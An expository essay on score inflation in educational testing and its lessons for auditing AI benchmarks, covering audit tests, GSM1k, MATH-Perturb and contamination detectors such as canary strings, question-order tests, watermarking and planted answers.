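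AI evaluators have often skipped the later steps. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many were presented as measuring something abstract, such as reasoning, without a clear definition of it, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies much the same reasoning as Kane's. Evaluators should match the evidence to the claim, because an exam result may be good evidence about similar exam questions but poor evidence about general reasoning.

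This kind of evidence can also become outdated once developers train for the benchmark. Suppose an evaluator tests 30 existing models on a new benchmark and finds that each extra 10 points goes with 8 more points on real maintenance work. After the benchmark becomes well known, a developer trains a model on its format, and the model gains 10 points on the benchmark but only one on real work. The original study was accurate, but it covered only models whose developers had not prepared for the benchmark and had no reason to pursue a higher score.

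Schools have had the same problem with tests. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, consider it well established that evidence from low-stakes conditions cannot justify using a test to hold schools accountable. They criticise validating a test and leaving responsibility for its later uses to others, because high-stakes use so often follows. AI evaluators should likewise plan from the start how to recheck a benchmark's scores once developers train for it.

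### The audit test

The usual check is an audit test, a second test of the same construct for which nobody has prepared. If a model's score on the benchmark rises by 20 points and its score on the audit test rises by 5, up to 15 points of the gain did not transfer:

possible inflation = gain on the benchmark − gain on the audit test

The two tests may simply differ in difficulty. Suppose the benchmark score rose from 50% to 70%. On a test where the earlier model already scored 91%, the same improvement in ability would raise the score to about 96% under the item response formula with a = 1. The two gains would also differ by 15 points, without any inflation. Ho and Polikoff describe a similar distortion in the share of pupils who reach a passing mark, which changes most for groups where that share is near 50%. An evaluator can avoid this distortion by choosing an audit test with a similar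 starting score or by comparing gains in log-odds.

The tests may also differ in content. If a developer has taught its model to repair Java programs and the audit test contains only Python, real learning will look like score inflation. Scores on some tests hardly change with any teaching. Educators call a test instructionally sensitive if its results reflect what pupils were taught and how well. An evaluator can check for the AI equivalent by training a small model broadly on the skill and seeing whether its audit score changes.

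Chance also affects the 15-point gap. Suppose both tests have 500 items, and one model is right and the other wrong on 30% of the benchmark's items and 20% of the audit's. The 95% margin of error on the gap is then about 6 points either way, or about 10 if the audit has only 100 items.

All these differences can make inflation look larger than it is, but similarity between the tests can hide it. If both tests use the same question format, practice with that format raises both scores, and some of the 5-point gain on the audit test will also be inflation.

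### One district, three comparisons

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) dealt with several of these problems in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*. They studied a large, poor urban district in the United States that had used two commercial tests, Test C until 1986 and Test B from 1987. In 1990 they gave Test C to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools. Scores are in grade equivalents, where 3.7 was the national average for that time of year and each 0.1 is a month of school.

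| Mathematics test | Median school's score |
|---|---|
| Test C in 1986, its last year as the official test | 4.25 |
| Test B in 1987, its first year | 3.7 |
| Test B in 1990 | 4.3 |
| Test C in 1990, as an audit | 3.83 |

Official scores fell when the test changed, then recovered. Over the same four years, scores on the old test fell by about four months. On newer norms, which made Test C comparable with Test B, the 1990 audit result was 3.7, six months below the official one. Changes in who attended the schools could not explain the overall decline, because minority enrolment had barely changed on average.

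Pupils may not have tried hard on a test that didn't count. To check, Koretz and colleagues gave other pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind. Their median scores were within a month of the official ones, so low motivation was probably not the cause. But practice on the official test a few weeks earlier could have offset weaker effort.

They also wrote an alternate test that covered the same content as Test B in other formats, including open-ended questions. Harder formats would have lowered scores anywhere, so they first used pupils in two other districts to put the alternate test on Test B's scale. Pupils in the study district still scored lower on the alternate test than on the official test, by 15 percentile points in mathematics and 7 in reading.

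If teachers had drilled the exact questions, the parallel form would have shown a gap in scores, but it showed almost none. The gap appeared only when the kind of question changed. In AI terms, the district seems to have trained on the test task much more than on the test set.

Reading scores were less consistent. The median school did about as well on Test C as on Test B in 1990. But official reading scores had hardly recovered since the change of test, so there was a smaller gain that could have been inflated.

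### Kentucky, Texas and the national test

A larger example comes from Kentucky, which introduced a new assessment, KIRIS, in 1992 and rewarded or penalised schools according to their results. Researchers could compare KIRIS scores with those from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that only a sample of pupils takes and that has no direct consequences for them. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS and fell slightly on NAEP. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) found that gains in mathematics were roughly four times as large on KIRIS as on NAEP.

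Kentucky's teachers largely agreed with this reading of the early results. When surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), they attributed their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

The state's fourth-grade reading average on NAEP then rose too, from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, but Lauress Wise noted that the share of pupils excluded from the average had also grown, from 3.9% to 8.9%. If the extra 5% would have scored 40 points below the rest (an invented figure), including them would have cut the 5.9-point gain to about 3.8, which is not statistically significant. Researchers used the excluded pupils' results on the state test to estimate how they would have scored on NAEP. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains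 Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that the gain remained significant.

So Kentucky's pupils probably did learn more by the end of the decade, even though the early official gains were exaggerated. But the Hoover Institution's *Learning from Kentucky's Failed Accountability System*, a critical account, reports that a third measure, the state's scores on the ACT college entrance exam, stayed flat through the 1990s while the national average rose slightly. The ACT mainly tests older pupils who plan to go to college, so it is a weak check on a fourth-grade reading programme.

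RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* reports a similar pattern. Researchers had noticed an odd relationship between scores on the state test and scores on tests they gave in a small, unrepresentative sample of schools, so they compared statewide results with NAEP. Gains on the state test were generally much larger than gains on NAEP.

Accountability can also raise scores on the audit test. Ho and Polikoff review two studies of No Child Left Behind, the 2001 law that made every American state test its pupils and act on the results. Both studies used NAEP to compare states that were new to test-based accountability with states that already had it. One found a gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation in elementary mathematics, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The other found similar gains in both elementary and middle-school mathematics. Effects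 in reading were small or absent. Pressure from a test can therefore build skill and inflate scores at the same time, and an evaluator needs an audit to measure how much of each occurred.

### Predictable questions and cheating

A pupil can be well prepared for a state test without having seen any of its questions. *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* (Jennings and Bearak, 2014) analysed item-level results from three states' tests. A few of the learning standards accounted for a large share of the points year after year, while others were never tested. Pupils did better on items from the frequently tested standards. This suggests that teachers concentrated on what they expected to be tested, although they may have considered those standards the most important anyway.

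AI evaluators can run the same comparison if they label each item by the skill it tests. A model has probably been prepared too narrowly if it scores much higher on skills that earlier editions tested often than on skills they rarely tested, and if that gap is wider than it was for older models.

Outright cheating shows up differently, in unexpected score jumps and suspicious answer patterns. Jacob and Levitt used these signs to estimate that serious cases occurred in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. According to Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*, the school system let them test their method in 2002 by retesting 117 classrooms under supervision a few weeks after the official exam. The 76 classrooms they suspected of cheating had shown gains nearly twice the typical size, and those gains vanished on the retest. Randomly chosen classrooms kept nearly all of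 their gains. Classrooms with large gains but ordinary answer patterns did even better on the reading retest and slightly worse in mathematics.

The most useful sign was a class that got easy questions wrong and hard ones right. An evaluator with item-level results can similarly look for models that fail easy problems but solve ones that almost no comparable model solves. Unusual but legitimate training could produce the same pattern, so it is a reason to retest the model, not proof of cheating.

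### Is it the stakes or the security?

Richard Phelps, a longtime critic of the research on score inflation, disagrees with its explanation of the cause. In *Teaching to the test* (2016), he argues that lax security causes inflation, whatever the stakes. He traces the debate to John Cannell, a West Virginia doctor who discovered in the 1980s that every state using certain commercial tests claimed to be above the national average. Schools gave these tests themselves, often reused the same questions for years, and faced no formal consequences for the results. Phelps says that college entrance and licensing exams, which have high stakes and tight security, show no inflation.

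In an earlier analysis of Cannell's data, *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps found no sign that states with high-stakes programmes had more score inflation. Low-achieving states had more, whether or not they had such a programme. He also objects that some researchers called a test high-stakes merely because newspapers reported its results. By that definition, almost every public test is high-stakes, and every AI leaderboard would be too.

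Phelps also makes a reasonable complaint about the 1991 study. Koretz and colleagues never named the district or its tests, so nobody can repeat the work, and they say only that people there perceived the testing as high-stakes. They do briefly explain what the secrecy protects their sources from, although Phelps says they don't. Many districts refused to take part because of the political risk, and one withdrew weeks before testing.

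But weak security doesn't explain the study's main result very well. If teachers had mostly taught leaked questions, scores should have dropped on the parallel form, and they didn't. Weak security also doesn't explain why pupils in Jennings and Bearak's data did best on frequently tested standards. Phelps's evidence from entrance exams is also weaker than it looks. He points out that average SAT scores fell over time, but an average can fall while coaching inflates some of the scores in it. To rule out inflation, somebody would have to compare gains on the exam with gains on an audit test.

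Both explanations can be right about different kinds of score inflation, since better security prevents training on the test set but does little to prevent training on the test task.

### Tests worth teaching to

Many reformers of the period hoped to make test preparation harmless by improving the test. *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that teachers judged by tests of simple skills spent little time on harder thinking. The reformers thought that if pupils instead had to write essays, explain their reasoning and carry out projects, teaching to the test would be good teaching.

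KIRIS was such a test. It used written answers, portfolios of pupils' work and practical tasks, but its scores still rose much faster than NAEP's. In the 1996 survey, teachers reported broad changes in their instruction as well as focused test preparation, so the design influenced what happened in classrooms but didn't make the scores trustworthy. Linn, Baker and Dunbar had warned in 1991 against assuming that more authentic assessments would automatically improve teaching.

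A test also has room for only a few long tasks, so results depend heavily on which ones appear, and teachers can easily remember them and prepare students for similar ones. A coding benchmark built from a few dozen realistic projects would have the same problems. Realistic tasks are still worth the expense when practicing for them builds skills that users need, but the evaluator has to audit their scores like any others.

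### Putting the audit inside the test

Separate audit tests are awkward because pupils may not take an extra test seriously, and an existing one such as NAEP covers different content from any one state's test and doesn't report results for individual schools. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) therefore proposes mixing the audit into the main test. Most items are familiar, and the others test the same skills in ways that pupils haven't practised. Pupils take both kinds under identical conditions.

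For AI, the evaluator could compare a new model's results with those of reference models that had no special preparation:

excess gap = (familiar − unfamiliar, new model) − (familiar − unfamiliar, reference models)

If the reference models average 60% on the familiar items and 54% on the unfamiliar ones, the unfamiliar items are probably about 6 points harder. A new model that scores 80% and 62% has an 18-point gap, which leaves 12 points to explain after accounting for difficulty. The evaluator should repeat the comparison in log-odds, because 6 points near 60% and 6 points near 90% represent different amounts of skill.

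For instance, the familiar items might all be clear bug reports, and the unfamiliar ones complaints from confused users about equally simple bugs. Both require a repair, but only the complaints can show that a model depends on the usual wording.

The evaluator must keep inventing new forms as developers learn the old ones, and must test each one on reference models before using it as an audit. A small set of items also gives an imprecise estimate, since the standard error on 100 items can be as large as 5 points. The evaluator could warn readers by publishing the gap between scores on familiar and unfamiliar items without releasing the items themselves, which would keep them usable for longer. If the unfamiliar items count towards the main score, developers also benefit from preparing more broadly.

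### GSM1k and its successors

The best-known audit of a language-model benchmark is GSM1k, which a team mostly from Scale AI described in the 2024 paper *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. The team hired people to write about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K without help from language models. They matched the two sets on how often people solved the problems, the number of solution steps and the size of the answers, so that a difference in difficulty would be unlikely to explain a gap between a model's scores on them.

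In the revised version of the paper, some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and a few families of models did worse at almost every size. The leading commercial models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had partly memorised it. Even models with clear drops solved many of the new problems, so their GSM8K scores were inflated but still reflected some real skill.

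GSM1k corresponds to the parallel form in the 1991 study. It can detect training on the test set but not training on the test task. Detecting both takes two audits, one with new items of the same kind and one that tests the same skill in another form. Suppose a model's score rises by 20 points on the benchmark, by 16 on the new items, and by 5 on the other form. If the tests are comparable in difficulty, about 4 of the 20 points came from knowing the items, 11 came from practice specific to the task, and 5 reflect improvement that carried over to the other form.

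Today's leading models solve nearly all problems of this kind, so a small gap between their GSM8K and GSM1k scores would reveal nothing about them. Other researchers have repeated the exercise on harder mathematics. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on competitions soon after they take place, and reports strong signs that models had trained on problems from the 2024 AIME competition.

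*MATH-Perturb* (2025) is closer to the 1991 study's alternate test. It took 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark and edited each in two ways. The original solution method still works after the simple edit but fails after the hard one. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on the hard edits than on the originals, and some models applied the familiar method where it no longer worked. Some of the drop is surely due to difficulty, since an edit that defeats the usual method often makes the problem harder.

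### Looking for leaked items directly

Writing a matched test takes months, so researchers have also looked for quicker signs that a model has trained on a benchmark. A cooperative developer can search its training data for runs of words that also appear in the test, but this misses paraphrased items. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on paraphrased test items until it matched GPT-4 on several benchmarks, and the usual search found nothing. They suggest having a language model compare the meaning of the closest matches, which catches more paraphrases but still requires access to the training data.

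Some evaluators put a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else, in their files so that developers can filter out any document that contains it. If a model can recite the code, at least one such document was probably in its training data. But people who copy questions to another website rarely copy the code too, and a model may have learned the code from a page that contained none of the questions.

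Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use the order of the questions. The order in a published file is often arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file has no reason to find that order more predictable than a shuffled one. The evaluator measures how probable the model finds the original order and, say, 99 random ones. If the original comes first, the chance of that happening by luck is

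p = 1 / (99 + 1) = 1%

The test gives a clear false-alarm rate, which most measures of familiarity don't. But it needs the model's probabilities, and it won't detect training on the questions if the developer shuffled them first. An evaluator who tests 200 models that weren't trained on the questions, at the 1% level, should expect to wrongly flag two of them.

*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer approach, which is to mark the questions before release. A language model rewords each question, using a secret key that makes certain words slightly more likely. A model that trains on these questions learns the same bias, and whoever holds the key can test for it. In experiments with 1-billion-parameter models, the test gave a p-value of about 0.001 when contamination had raised a score by 5 points.

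*DyePack* (2025) instead adds extra questions to the benchmark. Each contains one of several hidden patterns, and each pattern has a randomly chosen answer that is marked as correct. A model that gives those answers has probably trained on the benchmark file. With eight patterns and ten possible answers for each, a model that hasn't trained on the file has roughly a 0.5% chance of matching four or more.

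| Detector | Access that it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search for shared wording | The training data | Paraphrases and translations |
| Canary string | The training data, or a model that will recite the code | Copies of the items without the code |
| Order of the questions | The model's probabilities | Shuffled or scattered items |
| Watermarked wording | The secret key and the model's word-by-word predictions | Items that somebody has reworded again, and all older benchmarks |
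| Planted answers | Only the model's answers | Training on reworded questions or independently checked answers |
| New items of the same kind | Only the model's answers | Training on the test task |

A developer can evade any detector that relies on the original wording by having another model rewrite the questions. Testing on new questions still works in that case.

None of these methods can detect training on the test task. For that, an evaluator needs an audit test in another form or tune-before-test.

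A positive result from a contamination detector also doesn't show how much the leak raised a model's score. One model may have seen a benchmark once among trillions of words and gained nothing, while another may have gained ten points from a paraphrased copy that no detector flagged. Readers deciding how far to discount a score will learn more from comparing it with the model's score on fresh items than from proof that a file leaked.
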